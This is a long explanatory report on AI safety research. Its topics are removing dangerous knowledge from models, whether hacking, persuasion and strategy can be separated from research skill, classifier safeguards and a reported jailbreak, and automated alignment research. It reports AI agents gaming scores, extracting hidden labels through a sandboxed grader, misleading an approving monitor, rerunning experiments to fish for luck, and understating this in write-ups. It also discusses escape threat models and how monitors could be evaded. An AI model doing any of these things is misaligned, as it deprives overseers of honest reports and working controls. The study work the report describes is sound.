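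After the same 250 million tokens of ordinary training, the score was only 42.8%. But the researchers had put the new experts back during that training to absorb any dangerous knowledge, then deleted them again. When they trained the model without the experts, its score rose to 63.0%. The lower figure applies to developers who keep control of their AI. The higher one applies to somebody who stole the model, or to an AI that retrained a copy of itself, because they would train it without the experts.

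### Distilling an unlearned model

In distillation, a new "student" model learns to copy the outputs of a "teacher". Lee and colleagues realised that distillation could make unlearning last. If the teacher has unlearned a subject, its outputs show little knowledge of it for the student to copy. In their tests, students that started from random parameters were much slower to relearn the removed subject than their teachers.

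Training a student from random parameters costs a lot, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher. They calculated each of the copy's parameters as

(1 − α) × teacher's parameter + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the teacher to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0, the student is an undamaged copy and keeps the hidden abilities. If both are 1, the student starts from random parameters. More damage made the removal last better, but the student then needed more training to recover its useful abilities.

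With models of 100 million parameters, the method could match the durability of perfect filtering using 60–80% of the computation needed to retrain the model, and labels for only 0.01% of the training text. The results were weaker on Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The student relearned the WMDP material more slowly than a model that had only undergone unlearning, but its MMLU score was about 5% lower, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee's team suspects they trained it too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

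### The scale of the evidence

| Technique | Largest model tested | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 6.9 billion parameters | Substantial resistance through 10,000 steps |
| Filtering tokens | 1.8 billion | About ten times as durable as unlearning |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 35 billion | Ordinary training restored most of the knowledge |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million | Seven times as many steps as RMU |
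| Removable modules | 5 billion | About as durable as filtering, in a small test |
| Moving knowledge to new experts (REX) | 35 billion | Mostly lasted if the experts were present during training |
| Unlearning, then distilling | About 2 billion | Slower relearning than unlearning alone |

Public results for the methods that worked best against deliberate retraining cover only models far smaller than those companies now use for research. Filtering seems to remove more as models grow, but better models may also learn more from whatever the filter misses. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, from 2019, learned some basic French from scraps of it in English documents.

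### Getting the knowledge back without retraining

A model can use facts that aren't stored in its parameters. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models did well. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it reads dangerous material, stopped them from using the passage, but every defence tested failed when retraining was combined with supplied passages. An AI that can search the web could find such passages itself.

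This is less of a problem for a confined AI, because its developers choose what it reads. They could even take advantage of it by training an AI without papers on a dangerous subject, then giving it a paper when a task required one. The AI would lose access to the paper's contents when the task ended, as long as it couldn't save notes.

An able AI might also work out what the developers removed, so developers can rely less on an AI's ignorance as it gets better at original research. In one experiment, Lee's team removed multiplication and division from a small model but kept addition and subtraction. A model that could reason at length could still find 7 × 8 by adding eight sevens. An AI that had never read about a type of security flaw might likewise discover it by studying how a program works. The tests in these papers mostly measure how well a model predicts text or answers short questions,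 so they are weak evidence of what a strong reasoner could rediscover in a week.

### Facts and skills

O'Brien's team suspects that filtering training data works well for scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small share of documents. It seems to work much less well for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. Some models trained without toxic material were easier to trick into harmful behaviour. A skill such as persuasion may also be hard to filter out because it appears in novels, advertisements and everyday emails.

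Removing even factual knowledge of one subject can damage knowledge of others. When REX removed dangerous biology knowledge, the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU accounted for 57–75% of the fall in the overall score, though they make up only 15% of the questions. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, although further training restored most of the loss. Roland's team warns that if a dangerous ability overlaps too much with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them.

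Removing dangerous knowledge from a model can hinder alignment research. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers from training data if they describe how an AI could scheme, deceive people or sabotage their work. That might make most AIs safer, but it would handicap an AI whose job is to design tests for scheming.

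## Whether hacking, persuasion and strategy can be separated from research skill

To escape from a laboratory, an AI would probably need some mixture of hacking, persuading people to help it, and strategy (working out its own situation and planning around the people watching it). Developers can separate one of these abilities from research skill if they can build an AI that is good at alignment research but bad at that ability. That depends on how much the ability has in common with research skill and on whether AIs pick it up without being trained in it.

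### Hacking

A hacker finds a security flaw by reading unfamiliar code, guessing where its author made a mistake and testing the guess. A research engineer does much the same to find out why a training run failed. Writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the computer's owner has forbidden, is more specialised because the hacker has to get past several layers of protection. Alignment researchers seldom need to write exploits, except to test whether a sandbox is secure.

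AI companies report that their models have become better at hacking as their general abilities have improved. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find or exploit flaws. They attribute its skill to better coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at fixing flaws. Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. The UK AI Security Institute came to a similar view after testing an OpenAI model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. VentureBeat reports in *Enterprise AI coding grows teeth* that OpenAI had noticed the same pattern in its own models by the time it released GPT-5.2-Codex.

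This doesn't show that the link is unavoidable, since none of these companies was trying to break it. Anthropic did try with its next model, Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" hacking ability during training. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on a test of reproducing known security flaws, down from 73.8% for Opus 4.6, while its score on a difficult programming test rose by about 11 points. But Opus 4.7 also got worse at searching the web, which Anthropic presumably didn't intend, so the experiment may not have caused the small drop in hacking.

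According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company deliberately avoided training both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, released in July 2026, on hacking tasks. Opus 5 became much better at them anyway. Its *System Card* (2026) compares it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model at hacking at the time.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
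| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Attacks completed in several stages on simulated networks | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic considers Opus 5 about as good as Mythos 5 at AI research and development. If that is right, two models with similar research skill were almost equally good at finding flaws, but one was much better at exploiting them. This suggests that finding flaws comes with research skill and that writing exploits is partly separate from it.

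The gap offers only limited reassurance. Mythos 5 may write better exploits because it is a stronger model overall, regardless of what Anthropic left out of Opus 5's training. An AI also may not need clever exploits. An early version of Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 when the UK institute tested it on simulated company networks, and it completed one of the attacks in eight of ten attempts. These networks had outdated software and reused passwords, and nobody was defending them. A careless laboratory could have the same weaknesses. Anthropic also didn't think Opus 5 was close to being able to replace its researchers, and later said that Claude Fable 5.1 was still well below them. An AI that could do those researchers' work might also be much better at exploits.

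OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a more direct comparison. OpenAI gave its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, extra security training to produce GPT-5.6-Cyber. The specialised model was better at turning known flaws into exploits and at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. It did worse on another test of finding and reporting flaws, and OpenAI attributes this to its shorter reports. The general model also did better on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 steps, although its lead shrank when OpenAI doubled the limit.

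The models differed most in how often they refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95% of requests for advanced attack work, while the general model carried out 1.5%. Most of the skill must already have been in the general model, so a developer who left out the security training would get an AI that refused more often but was nearly as good at hacking.

### Blocking requests instead

If developers can't remove a skill, they can try to stop the AI from using it. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation and stop Fable 5 from responding if they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. At launch, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic says this happened in less than 5% of sessions.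 It also says that in tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks.

Fable 5 still has hacking skills. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives to selected security organisations with some of the safeguards removed. The classifiers are therefore a form of containment. They might stop a confined AI from hacking its way out, because they check what the AI writes as well as what people ask it. But if an AI copied itself to another computer, it could run there without the classifiers.

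Blocking can also fail. By 12 June, researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several security flaws and show how to exploit one of them. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), much weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the method hadn't exposed the model's more dangerous skills. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks ordinary programming and debugging more often than before.

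Such mistakes are partly deliberate, because Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Suppose that 100 requests in 100,000 come from attackers, and that a classifier catches 99 of them but also blocks 2% of the harmless requests. It would block about 2,000 harmless requests, or 95% of everything it blocked.

These restrictions mostly hinder people who work in the blocked subjects. At launch Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. By the autumn Anthropic had narrowed the biology classifier, but its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still advised against using the model for professional biology research. Security researchers have had similar trouble with other companies' models. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that an unnamed American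 model refused requests from Hugging Face, which had to use a Chinese open model instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained that "analyzing an attack looks a lot like preparing one".

Capability limits affected AI research too. Deep in the documentation for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the angry reaction. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science" and "anti-safety". Anthropic apologised within a day or so and made the limits visible. By the autumn, they covered a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips and the systems that train very large models. Few alignment experiments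 require these tasks.

Hidden limits would be especially harmful in alignment research. If an AI suggested a poor training method, researchers couldn't tell whether that was its best idea or it was holding back. They would also have trouble telling the safeguard from sabotage. Visible limits avoid this problem, but alignment researchers often need AIs to attack other models, and a classifier might wrongly flag this as the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. A company could turn the classifiers off for its own research, but it would then lose their protection while giving the AI the most access.

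### Persuasion

A researcher has to explain results and argue for an interpretation of them. This takes knowledge, clear writing and some idea of what the reader doubts, all of which also help with persuasion. But a researcher doesn't need to be able to change a stranger's mind about immigration or talk a guard into breaking the rules.

The best evidence on what makes an AI persuasive comes from three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025). In these experiments, 19 language models tried to change the opinions of almost 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. The researchers compared how persuasive the models were with how much computation was used to train them, and also gave some models extra training in persuasion.

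Larger models were slightly more persuasive. With each tenfold increase in computation, a conversation moved people's opinions about 1.6 percentage points further. Two versions of GPT-4o, which presumably differed mainly in their later training, were about 3.5 points apart, more than the trend would predict for a hundredfold increase in computation.

Training models to persuade made a bigger difference, increasing the effect by as much as 51%. The most successful method used a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. With this method, a small open model with 8 billion parameters was about as persuasive as the original GPT-4o. Telling a model how to argue increased the effect by up to 27%, while tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point.

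Containment requires an AI that is good at research without being very persuasive. The small model shows the reverse, that an AI can be persuasive without being much good at research. The weak effect of model size on persuasiveness is better evidence that such an AI is possible, since it suggests that a company could make its models much more capable without making them much more persuasive, as long as it didn't train them to persuade.

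Leaving out persuasion training might even improve the AI's research. The most persuasive models worked mainly by packing their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The AI needs to be able to cite facts to do research, so it will keep some persuasive ability, but learning to make up evidence would make its research worse.

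However, a company could accidentally train its AI to persuade by rewarding research that merely looks right. Supervision by debate has the same problem, because an AI learns to debate by winning over a judge. Either way, the AI would be practising on the kind of people who supervise it, which is more worrying than practising on voters. Developers could reduce the risk by rewarding results that people have reproduced, but that doesn't work for judgements that people can't check.

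It is also unclear how well an AI's ability to shift political opinions predicts its ability to persuade someone to help it escape. A person risks nothing by moving a few points on a survey, but a guard who helps an AI could lose their job. However, an AI may be able to choose whom it talks to, and the agent that used a fake second identity on GitHub did not need unusual eloquence.

There is less evidence from 2026. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a campaign to influence public opinion by itself. A version without safeguards fell well short of the ability required, and the released version refused to try. Opus 5 was one of the company's best models for AI research at the time, so this fits the view that a model can be good at research without being equally good at persuasion. But running a campaign also involves managing accounts and coordinating many messages, and a model could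 fail at that and still be very persuasive in a single conversation.

### Strategy

Strategy depends partly on planning, and developers can't take planning away from an AI that has to run research projects lasting weeks. They have more control over what it knows. An AI that doesn't know which monitor checks its work, or when its developers test it, can't easily plan around the monitor or the tests.

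Developers could keep an AI ignorant by filtering such material out of its training data. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, an early proposal, argues that they would lose little by doing this. Posts from alignment forums make up a tiny fraction of the text that large models learn from, and developers already leave out other material, such as pornography. If AIs turned out to need the filtered text, existing models could write plausible but subtly wrong alignment research to mislead a misaligned AI. Whatever its merits for other AIs, this fake research would ruin an AI intended for alignment research, which would learn its subject from deliberate errors.

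Researchers have since tried filtering discussions of AI systems out of training data, mainly to see whether reading about badly behaved AIs makes models behave badly. They found that adding examples of well-behaved AIs worked much better, and one of them said the team didn't expect to recommend filtering. Models that had never read about misalignment would probably understand AI much less well, which would make them worse at alignment research and at advising policymakers.

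Filtering could also make a model's behaviour worse. A model that has never read about reward hacking is less likely to try it, but may still discover it by chance during training. One argument against filtering is that such a model would lack the context to recognise that what it was doing was wrong, so being rewarded for it might do more damage. All of this concerns what models are inclined to do. Containment depends on how well they can plan around their overseers, and the experiments didn't measure whether filtering made them worse at that.

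Models often work out that they are in a test without being told. Anthropic saw this more often in Opus 5 than it would have liked, though less than in some other recent models. It responded mainly by making the tests more realistic, using real sandboxes and the company's own code. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Leike's team had made Opus 4.5 less suspicious by removing some of its training data, so developers have some control over this. But a model that rarely wonders whether it is being tested might still be able to tell if it had a reason to.

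Anthropic also tests whether its models can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Opus 5 was better at this than some recent models but worse than Mythos Preview, which came out three months earlier. This is weak evidence that the ability doesn't always rise with research skill.

The more basic problem for alignment research is that the AI has to study some of the facts developers want to hide from it. Developers can withhold details such as the passwords to its monitoring system or the dates of its next tests, because it can do a lot of good work without them. But an AI that designs tests for scheming has to know how models recognise tests, what monitors tend to miss and how earlier models got caught. It can also learn from its assignments. If it is asked to improve a lie detector, it can infer that its developers use one and aren't satisfied with it.

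Developers could supervise the AI with methods it doesn't study. But then they couldn't use its best ideas to supervise it, or ask it to look for weaknesses in their methods, because either would show the AI how its own supervision worked. Dividing the work between copies that can't communicate would help, because no copy would see the whole system. However, someone would have to combine the pieces, and a person doing this would need to understand the research well enough to replace the AI at one of its hardest tasks.

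### Which is easiest to separate

Persuasion is probably the easiest of the three to separate from research skill. The evidence supports moderate confidence in this, because the experiments were very large but tested persuasion on political opinions, using models that are now old. Confidence should be lower if companies come to rely on human approval to train AIs for research that nobody can check.

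An AI good enough at programming to do alignment research will very likely also be good at finding security flaws. This has happened with several models from two companies, including one that Anthropic tried to avoid training in this skill. There is little reason to be confident that writing exploits will remain partly separate from research skill. Opus 4.8 was about 80 percentage points behind Mythos 5 at writing Firefox exploits, but Opus 5 was only 36 points behind.

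Strategy is probably the hardest to separate, at least in an alignment researcher, because alignment research involves studying how people supervise AI. An AI that designs proteins could do its work nearly as well without knowing about its overseers. This is the least certain part of the ranking, because it is based on the subject of the research and hardly at all on measurement. Developers could test it by training two similar models, one with text about AI supervision and one without, and comparing how well each designs tests for scheming and evades a monitor.

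## What AI has achieved on alignment problems with a measurable score

Keeping dangerous skills out of an AI is only worth doing if the AI can still do useful alignment research. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which teams of Claude agents did such research largely by themselves. People chose the problems and an automatic way to score solutions, and the agents searched for methods that scored higher.

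### Weak-to-strong supervision

The first experiment, from April, was about how people could supervise an AI more capable than they are. Researchers can study this now by using a small, weak model in place of the human. In this setup, called weak-to-strong supervision, the weak model labels examples and a stronger model trains on the labels, including the wrong ones. Ideally, the stronger model learns the task the labels were meant to teach and does it better than the weak model.

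Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Their score was the "performance gap recovered" (PGR) that Leike describes:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy the student would reach if trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% after learning from the teacher has a PGR of 5/20, or 0.25, and one that reaches 79% has a PGR of 0.95.

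Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours combined, and their best method scored 0.97. Each agent could write code and train models in its own sandbox, and the agents shared findings on a forum. Their work cost about $18,000 in model calls and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

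The humans' work would have cost about as much as the agents'. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its second experiment. The humans only tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. But a company can start another nine agents whenever it likes, which it can't do with experienced researchers.

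The agents did need some direction. Wen's team gave each one a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on the same few ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they could plan for themselves, they first tested an idea using little compute and ran the full training only if it passed.

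### One of the agents' methods

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct. It first prompts the untrained student to pick the better reply, using several wordings and showing the replies in both orders. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, such as those where the teacher had low confidence and the student gave the same answer every time. Finally, it combines the teacher's labels with the student's answers using Bayes' rule.

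Suppose the student's answers give reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chose B. A still has a 61% chance of being better if the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one, but only a 21% chance if the teacher is right 90% of the time. The student trains on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels. The method then repeats the calculation with the trained student's answers, which should be better than its earlier ones.

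A statistician would find nothing surprising here, and the method can work only if the untrained student already has some idea of the answer. Wen's team found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, though a few seemed alien. Understanding and checking the solutions took the team far less time than inventing them would have, so in this case checking research was easier than doing it.

### Trying the methods elsewhere

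The agents could submit as many solutions as they liked, so part of the 0.97 probably came from fitting the particular test questions. Results on other tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 when researchers used it for judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 for judging code, about double what the humans' methods scored on code. The second method they tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained opinions, and the student knew much less about code.

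Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. According to the technical account, this was the method that scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tried at that scale. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's own summary both instead describe the result as a failure of the best method.

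Wen's team thinks the trial failed because Sonnet 4's judgments of the replies were too weak to correct the labels, perhaps because the researchers had asked for a one-letter answer with no reasoning. A single trial can't show that the agents' methods are useless on large models, but the experiment's most impressive result comes from two small models, and nobody has shown that the methods behind it would help with a large one.

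### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and had the student choose it and ignore the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also sorted programs by which model had written them, because some models made more mistakes than others. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

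The agents got around part of the containment. The researchers kept the correct labels on a separate server that returned only a score, but an agent could change only one answer and submit again. If the score went up, the new answer was right. The agents used this to extract the labels for the five questions they were least sure about. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

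The agents needed no hacking skill to do this. The channel carried a single number, but they still used it to get information that the sandbox was supposed to block. An oracle that receives feedback on its answers could similarly learn things its operators meant to hide.

### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment, from August 2026, was closer to the everyday work of making a model behave well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking, reward hacking and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone has hidden in a document or web page.

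Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. The agent wasn't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 read the code before it ran, and another checked that the code matched the paper.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the new method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. The researchers also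 rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The methods also reduced all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The models also did better on almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit with conversations of up to five turns. These results are much stronger evidence of real improvement than a high score on the original benchmarks. But when agents worked on only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise, so their success depended on how well people had chosen the measures.

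The agents mostly refined ideas from the literature. Nearly all (98%) of the methods they proposed for reducing sycophancy were versions of one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Refining published ideas may be enough to fix a known fault, but it is little evidence that the agents could develop a new theory of alignment.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

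Chen's team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to design a method, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved all the benchmarks and passed the tests of general ability.

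The agents' lead over human researchers is smaller when measured against the best human method than against the average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six people's proposals closed 20% on average. It also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

The humans also never saw their methods run. Someone who could fix a mistake or adjust a setting after a first attempt would probably have done better, so the researchers don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. As a made-up example, if 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was.

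In 30 other runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas but did no better than agents that chose their own direction. On problems like these, where a team can test 150 methods in two days, a good first idea seems to add little. Labour is also cheap, at about $4 an hour per agent for model calls, not counting the chips that trained the models.

Monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the copy of Claude that approved its plans. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt.

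The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. The agents were easy to catch because they often described their tricks openly in their written reasoning, and the researchers say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A model that tried to hide its cheating might have a lower measured rate while producing worse research.

### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

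In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. This is a small trial of the chain in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, where each agent helps align the next. Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 datasets, and the best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

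That is a striking result for so little data, and it is the best evidence so far that a model can do part of this job for a stronger one. But the two models are very close in capability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The early version had already trained on some alignment data, and the final score comes from Petri audits, the same measure Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with many failures besides these ten. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive long further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on it.

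### Auditing and monitoring

Other researchers have used AI to look for deliberately planted faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to disclose those behaviours. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each one and made ten guesses about what was wrong. With an ordinary chat window, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The rate rose to 58.0% when the agent could have a second model write many varied passages for the model under investigation to continue.

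The agent did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it, where the same tool raised its success rate above 80%. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all when those models had also had the stronger training against confessing. A model that learned to scheme by itself might be more like these difficult cases. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped less than good questioning, and one meant to make the tested model more honest cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%.

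A newer way of reading a model's internals looks more promising. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Auditing agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully with this system than without it. Anthropic also used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention one.

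AI has also designed monitors. Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to search for a better probe for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and reduced the test error from 3.5% with an ordinary design to 2.5%, about as good as the researchers' own best designs. Some of the apparent progress during the search was noise. When the researchers separately had AlphaEvolve write prompts to get past safeguards, it sometimes wrote prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring code counted a missing answer as a success.

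### Interpretability

*letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* reports an overnight run in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features that ideally each stand for one concept. The test used an artificial network whose true features were known. Claude raised the autoencoder's score from 0.88 to 0.95, and with occasional suggestions it reached 0.97 the next day, which the author had not thought possible. One of Claude's ideas came from a 2010 paper the author had never heard of.

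The author hasn't been able to show that the improvements work on real language models, partly because testing one change properly can cost more than $1,000. Claude was also overconfident, and announced that one idea didn't work after a bug had kept the experiment from testing anything. A commenter who had worked on the Gemini probes suspected that many such gains are noise, since an AI can try far more ideas than a person and keep whichever scores best by luck.

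Agents do less well when they have to use such a tool to understand a model. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, asked ten agents to find which of 131,072 features best represented a concept such as Portuguese. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, while features chosen by experts scored 85.6. The agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond only to the right text, with a top score of 92.9 against 98.9. But the best agent scored 31.5 against the experts' 57.8 when the researchers used the features to change what the model wrote, and agents often misread their own measurements.

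*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an agent's explanations of small parts of networks with those of human experts on six tasks, and warned that an agent may match the experts because it has memorised their published papers.

### What people still had to supply

In most of this work, people first turned a vague worry into a score, then repeatedly fixed the score when agents exploited it. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, thinks designing such measures is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research and expects it to be automated later than running the experiments. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that when agents build benchmarks, people are still pivotal, especially for coming up with ideas. The agents in that study also couldn't reliably pinpoint where a solution had gamed its score.

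Some failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet, or because they were too minor in earlier models to be worth measuring. Chen's team adds that some may appear only when a model works for days at a time. An agent that can now test a method in half an hour may then need several days per test, so progress would slow just as the problems became more serious. These experiments also don't cover tasks that are too fuzzy to score.

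Even so, the results show that AIs nowhere near able to solve alignment for superintelligence can find better training methods for known faults, and do it faster than experienced people working without feedback. These models were also poor at writing exploits by the standards of later ones. An AI can therefore be useful for this kind of work while well below genius level. But the same skills would speed up capabilities research, as Leike warned in 2022.

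### Agents rather than oracles

The Claude agents wrote and ran code, trained other models on powerful chips, and read one another's results. None of these useful AI researchers was an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Containment that allows this kind of research has to allow all of these activities, but an AI in a sandbox where it can train models might also run a copy of itself or train a model to behave badly.

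In a test on sycophancy, the agents did no worse when Chen's team took away their internet access. Their score fell by nearly nine points without the survey of earlier research that other agents had prepared, and by about six without the shared forum. Each test was a single run, so the figures are rough. They suggest that developers could disconnect such a laboratory from the internet if they first supplied it with the right papers, but that stopping the agents from talking to each other would hurt their performance.

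People could also run the AI's code themselves instead of letting it run anything. At 15 minutes each, reading and starting the 1,601 methods in the August study would take about 400 hours, which a company could afford. The delay would be a bigger problem, because an agent often has to see an error before it can fix it. This arrangement would suit Sonnet 5's job better, because Sonnet 5 produced only data. Someone who spent two minutes on each of its 2,400 examples could read them all in 80 hours, although harmless-looking examples could still teach a model something harmful.

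The 28 human researchers worked under much the same limits as an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They read the literature, thought about the problem and proposed a method without ever seeing it run. The agents' first attempts were often worse than the best human proposals, and the agents needed hours of trial and error to surpass them. As an oracle, Opus 4.8 would probably have done worse than the best humans on many of these problems.

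## How AI performs on research without a score

In Anthropic's two experiments, the agents could always check a score to see whether a new method had beaten the last one. Research on a new question rarely has such a quick check. The researcher has to choose an idea, decide how long to persist with it, and judge whether the results mean anything. Several groups tested AIs on work like this in the second half of 2026, and the AIs did much worse.

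### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether an AI could match a recent human invention it had never read about (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and asked them for a new training technique that would outperform a strong existing one. The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could measure how well their trained models did, but they had to come up with the idea themselves.

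On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after adjusting for its much slower training. Even this improvement seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

When their ideas failed, both models reran almost identical training runs to get a better result by luck. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the techniques at length without making clear that they had very little effect or were not new. The researchers therefore had to check every result themselves.

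Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still fell short of its results, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only problem. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. An experienced researcher who knew that the published method worked would have first suspected a mistake in those experiments.

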